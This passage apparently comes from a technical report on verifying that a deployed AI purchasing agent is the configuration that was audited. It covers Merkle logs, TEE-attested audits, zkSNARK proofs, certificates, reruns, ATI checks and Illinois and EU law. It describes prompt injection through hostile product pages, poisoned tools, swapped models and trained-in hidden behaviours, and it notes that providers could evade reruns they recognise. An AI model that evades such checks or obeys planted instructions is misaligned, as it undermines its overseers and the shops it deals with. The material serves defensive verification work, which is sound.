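The digests can leak more than that if they cover something easy to guess, like the manifest's entry for precision. If a competitor can predict everything in an entry except an amount of up to $500, they have only 50,000 possibilities to try, one for each cent. Encrypting the entry doesn't prevent this, because the digest is computed from the readable text. Each entry also needs a random string.

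If a customer asks the firm to erase personal data, the firm can't remove an entry from a Merkle log without breaking later proofs, but it can destroy the event key that decrypts the content. It must also destroy the batch key, since anyone who holds that key can regenerate the event key. Even then, a digest of the readable text would let someone confirm a guess at what it said. Zhang proposes hashing the encrypted text instead, so that no one can check a guess once the keys are destroyed, but PunkGo doesn't do this yet.

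Passwords and similar secrets should never enter the log. NovaFabric searches each run for them, removes what it finds and signs a statement of what it removed and where. In testing, it caught all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that the signed statement covers only what the search found, so a password in an unfamiliar format could remain in a file whose signature is valid.

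## Is the deployed agent the one that was tested?

Suppose that in January a testing company put the purchasing agent through 400 simulated orders. Forty of them led to product pages with planted instructions, and the agent ignored all the planted instructions. In June the firm still shows this result to new shops, although it has since edited the system prompt and added a price alert tool. The result therefore comes from an agent that the firm no longer runs.

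A test score applies to the configuration that was tested. For example, Claude Fable 5's score on one set of science questions depended heavily on whether a second model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. If a test report gives only a product's name, a shop that receives an order from an agent can't tell which configuration was tested or whether the agent has that configuration.

### Four links between a test and an order

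To apply January's result to an order in June, the auditor needs:

1. the digest of the configuration that the testing company tested
2. evidence that the test ran on that configuration, and not on a more cautious one that the firm prepared for the occasion
3. evidence that the agent placing the order is running it now
4. a rule, agreed before the test, for which changes the firm can make without a new test.

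The toy digests from the January and June snapshots show how far the purchasing agent falls short.

| Link | What the auditor has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tested configuration | Digest 48 | The model's weights, because the firm could hash only their name |
| The test ran on it | The firm's log of the test | Evidence from a machine or company the firm doesn't control |
| It is running now | Digest 75, in June's log | A match with 48, and evidence from the provider's server |
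| Permitted changes | Nothing | The rule |

The firm can fix much of this itself. It can pay for a new test of June's configuration, run its own software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and agree on a rule for retesting. The rule might let the agent's memory grow as long as the firm repeats the test with the 40 hostile pages every month, but require the full test after any change to the model, the tools or the spending limit.

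The weakest link is the third, and specifically the model, because only the provider can supply direct evidence of what its server is running.

### Tests inside trusted hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that uses TEEs for both the test and the later service. The design also keeps the developer's weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train on them.

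1. The TEE attests to its own software and to a new public key. The developer and the auditor check this report, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the TEE can read them.
2. The TEE hashes both, runs the test and signs a report that ties the two digests to the score. The report goes into a transparency log.
3. When the provider later serves customers, another TEE fetches the report and hashes the model that the provider loads. If the digest is different, it shuts down.
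4. Each customer receives an attestation with every answer, linking the prompt and the answer to the model's digest and its score.

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to Llama 3.1 8B. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they ran a 4-bit copy of the model there. They also ran the 4-bit copy on an ordinary CPU and the 16-bit model on a GPU.

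| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics chip. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave costs 48 times as much as the graphics chip. They report 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. They expect graphics chips with built-in TEEs to cut the overhead to about fivefold.

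The design has an optional first step for models too large for the TEE. The developer proves that a smaller, lower-precision copy came from the full model, has the auditor test the copy, and then deploys the full model. The auditor therefore tests a different configuration from the one deployed, and the attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit copy was 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the 16-bit model, partly because it also had a shorter context window.

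The attested score also covers only the model, not the whole agent. The benchmarks supplied their own system prompts, such as an instruction to be a knowledgeable assistant. To test the purchasing agent this way, the firm would have to put its system prompt, tools and guardrail inside the TEE along with the model. A shop couldn't tell from the model's toxicity score how the agent handles a hostile product page.

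### Proofs of a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove a test result cryptographically. For each test question, the developer generates a zero-knowledge proof that a model with a particular weight digest gave the reported answer. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all contain the same digest, and add up the score.

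A developer that wants to hide the individual answers can generate an additional proof that covers only the total. This stops competitors from training on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from finding problems that don't show up in the total. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces.

After deployment, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same digest as the tested one produced it. The provider generates a proof only when challenged, so it can still reply to customers at normal speed. Random challenges would probably catch a provider that often uses another model.

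In 2024, generating these proofs took too much time and storage to be practical for any useful language model. For a model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds to generate and 2.69 seconds to check, and the prover needed a 219 GB key file. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. Even a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. At FlashProve's reported speed, 500 short questions would take a little over an hour with a model more than a million times larger.

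South and colleagues warn that such a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A developer that trained its model on the test questions could produce a valid proof of an inflated score. Keeping the questions secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do, makes this harder.

### Binding the tools, the model and the records

An agent can acquire a new tool after testing while its credentials remain valid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes three guarantees to prevent this and related problems.

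The first guarantee is that an agent can't use a protected resource if its tool list has changed since it was certified. The agent carries a certificate that names its model and contains a digest of its tool list. Before granting access, a checkpoint hashes the current list and compares the result with that digest. The second guarantee is that the agent's output can be verified as coming from the declared model, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a cryptographic proof or a rerun. The third is that an agent can't later invent the input it received, because the sender and the receiver both sign each exchange in a hash-chained log.

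The certificate provides a strict version of the fourth link, because any change to the tools invalidates it until a person or organisation approves the new list. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 100 microseconds. This estimate excludes the time people spend reviewing the updates. Zhou suggests reducing approvals by accepting any version of a tool within a stated range, but then the agent may run versions that nobody has tested.

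Memory is deliberately outside the digest, so the certificate survives ordinary use. Like the firm's manifest, the certificate can identify closed models and tools only by published details such as the name and version, so Zhou relies on reruns to catch changes behind those names. If a model passes n independent reruns, the share of requests on which it differs noticeably from the declared model is, with confidence 1 − α, at most:

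```
ε = 1 − α^(1/n)
```

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01, so 50 successful reruns give a limit of 8.8% and 200 give 2.3%. These limits hold only if the reruns resemble the agent's real work and the provider can't recognise them. A model that had passed 200 reruns could still misbehave on about 23 of the next 1,000 orders.

Zhou tested reruns on nine models from seven providers at a temperature of zero. The main measure was the share of characters that match at the same position in two answers. It averaged 0.538 for two answers from the same model and 0.114 for answers from different models. The same-model average ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The best single threshold was 0.146, just below Kimi's average, so an honest provider of Kimi would often fail. Across all nine models, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions at that threshold add up to about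 43%. Like MMD, the measure is sensitive to a single extra character near the start of an answer.

Deliberately altered models were easier to detect. Zhou trained hidden behaviours into three small open models, and reruns with ten prompts detected 99.1% of the alterations. Before relying on that figure, an auditor would need to know how often the test flags an unaltered copy of the model being audited.

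In the largest experiment, five agents worked together on research tasks using real calls to Claude. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. It added about 10 milliseconds to runs that lasted about a minute. In one attack, an agent certified for Claude Sonnet 4 called Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and the checkpoint detected the wrong model name. In another, the model name was right but the agent returned text that an attacker had supplied, and only a rerun revealed the substitution.

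Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it. Suppose nobody can check which model runs the agent that specialises in paper. Rerunning the purchasing agent would show that it handled the paper agent's recommendation correctly, but not whether the recommendation came from the model that the testing company examined.

### Refusing to deal with an altered agent

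*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents from different organisations that makes a matching configuration a condition of service. The firm deploying an agent would write the approved model, tool list and system prompt digest into the agent's identity token. Each request would then carry a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment. The service receiving the request would compare the report with the token and refuse the request if they differ.

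Nguyen and Husain tested the approach in a simulated federation of eight organisations. They ran each attack in about 75 trials with five models and measured how often it was stopped.

| Change to the agent | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned search tool | 81% | 100% |
| An altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

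Without the check, an attack failed only when the model refused to comply. The replacement model did its job, so there was nothing to notice. ATI's checks took about 174 microseconds per request in total, not counting the time to hash the system prompt.

The perfect scores show that the comparison works when its inputs are true. Nguyen and Husain state that they simulated these checks as comparisons and hashes within a single process, without signed reports or hardware attestation. Their released software package does use signed reports, but the machine that runs the agent produces them, so a dishonest operator could report the approved configuration while running another. The simulated tool check also compared only the names of the tool's module and function, so it might miss an edit that kept both names. ATI is currently best at catching honest mistakes and intruders who can change an agent's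 settings but don't control its host.

### What the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds would exclude the firm but might include its provider.

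From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. The audit therefore examines the developer's procedures. An auditor could confirm that a company reviews every new model carefully without comparing the reviewed weights with those on its servers.

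The Act comes closest to the four links by requiring the developer to explain, in the framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need another review. The developer therefore writes its own rule for permitted changes. The table of obligations in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* includes no requirement to prove that the running configuration is the audited one. It does list a ban, from 1 January 2027, on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

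The record-keeping duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes an agent that buys art supplies. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. The article doesn't require a digest of the configuration or proof that the system is running a particular one. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks a system against the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A similar exception would suit the purchasing agent's memory.

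### When the configuration matches

If the firm restores January's configuration and the provider attests to its model, all four links hold, and the shop knows it is dealing with the agent the testing company tested. The shop still doesn't know whether the agent will behave as well as it did in the test, because the agent's inputs, memory and outside tools have changed.

Nguyen and Husain's experiment included prompt injection, which doesn't change the agent's configuration. The attack failed in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with all of ATI's blocking checks turned on. The outcome depended mostly on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

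Memory can have a similar effect. If one of the 120 notes added since January wrongly records that the studio has approved a supplier's prices, the agent may stop comparing them, even though its configuration digest is still 48. Different results from the product search service could also change what it buys. The firm can reduce these risks by repeating the test with the agent's current memory and live tools, and by dating each result.

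Even if nothing has changed since the test, its size limits what it can show. The agent resisted all 40 hostile pages in January, but by Zhou's formula, with 95% confidence, it might still obey up to 7% of pages like them. But attackers don't pick their pages at random, and they can keep rewriting one until it works.
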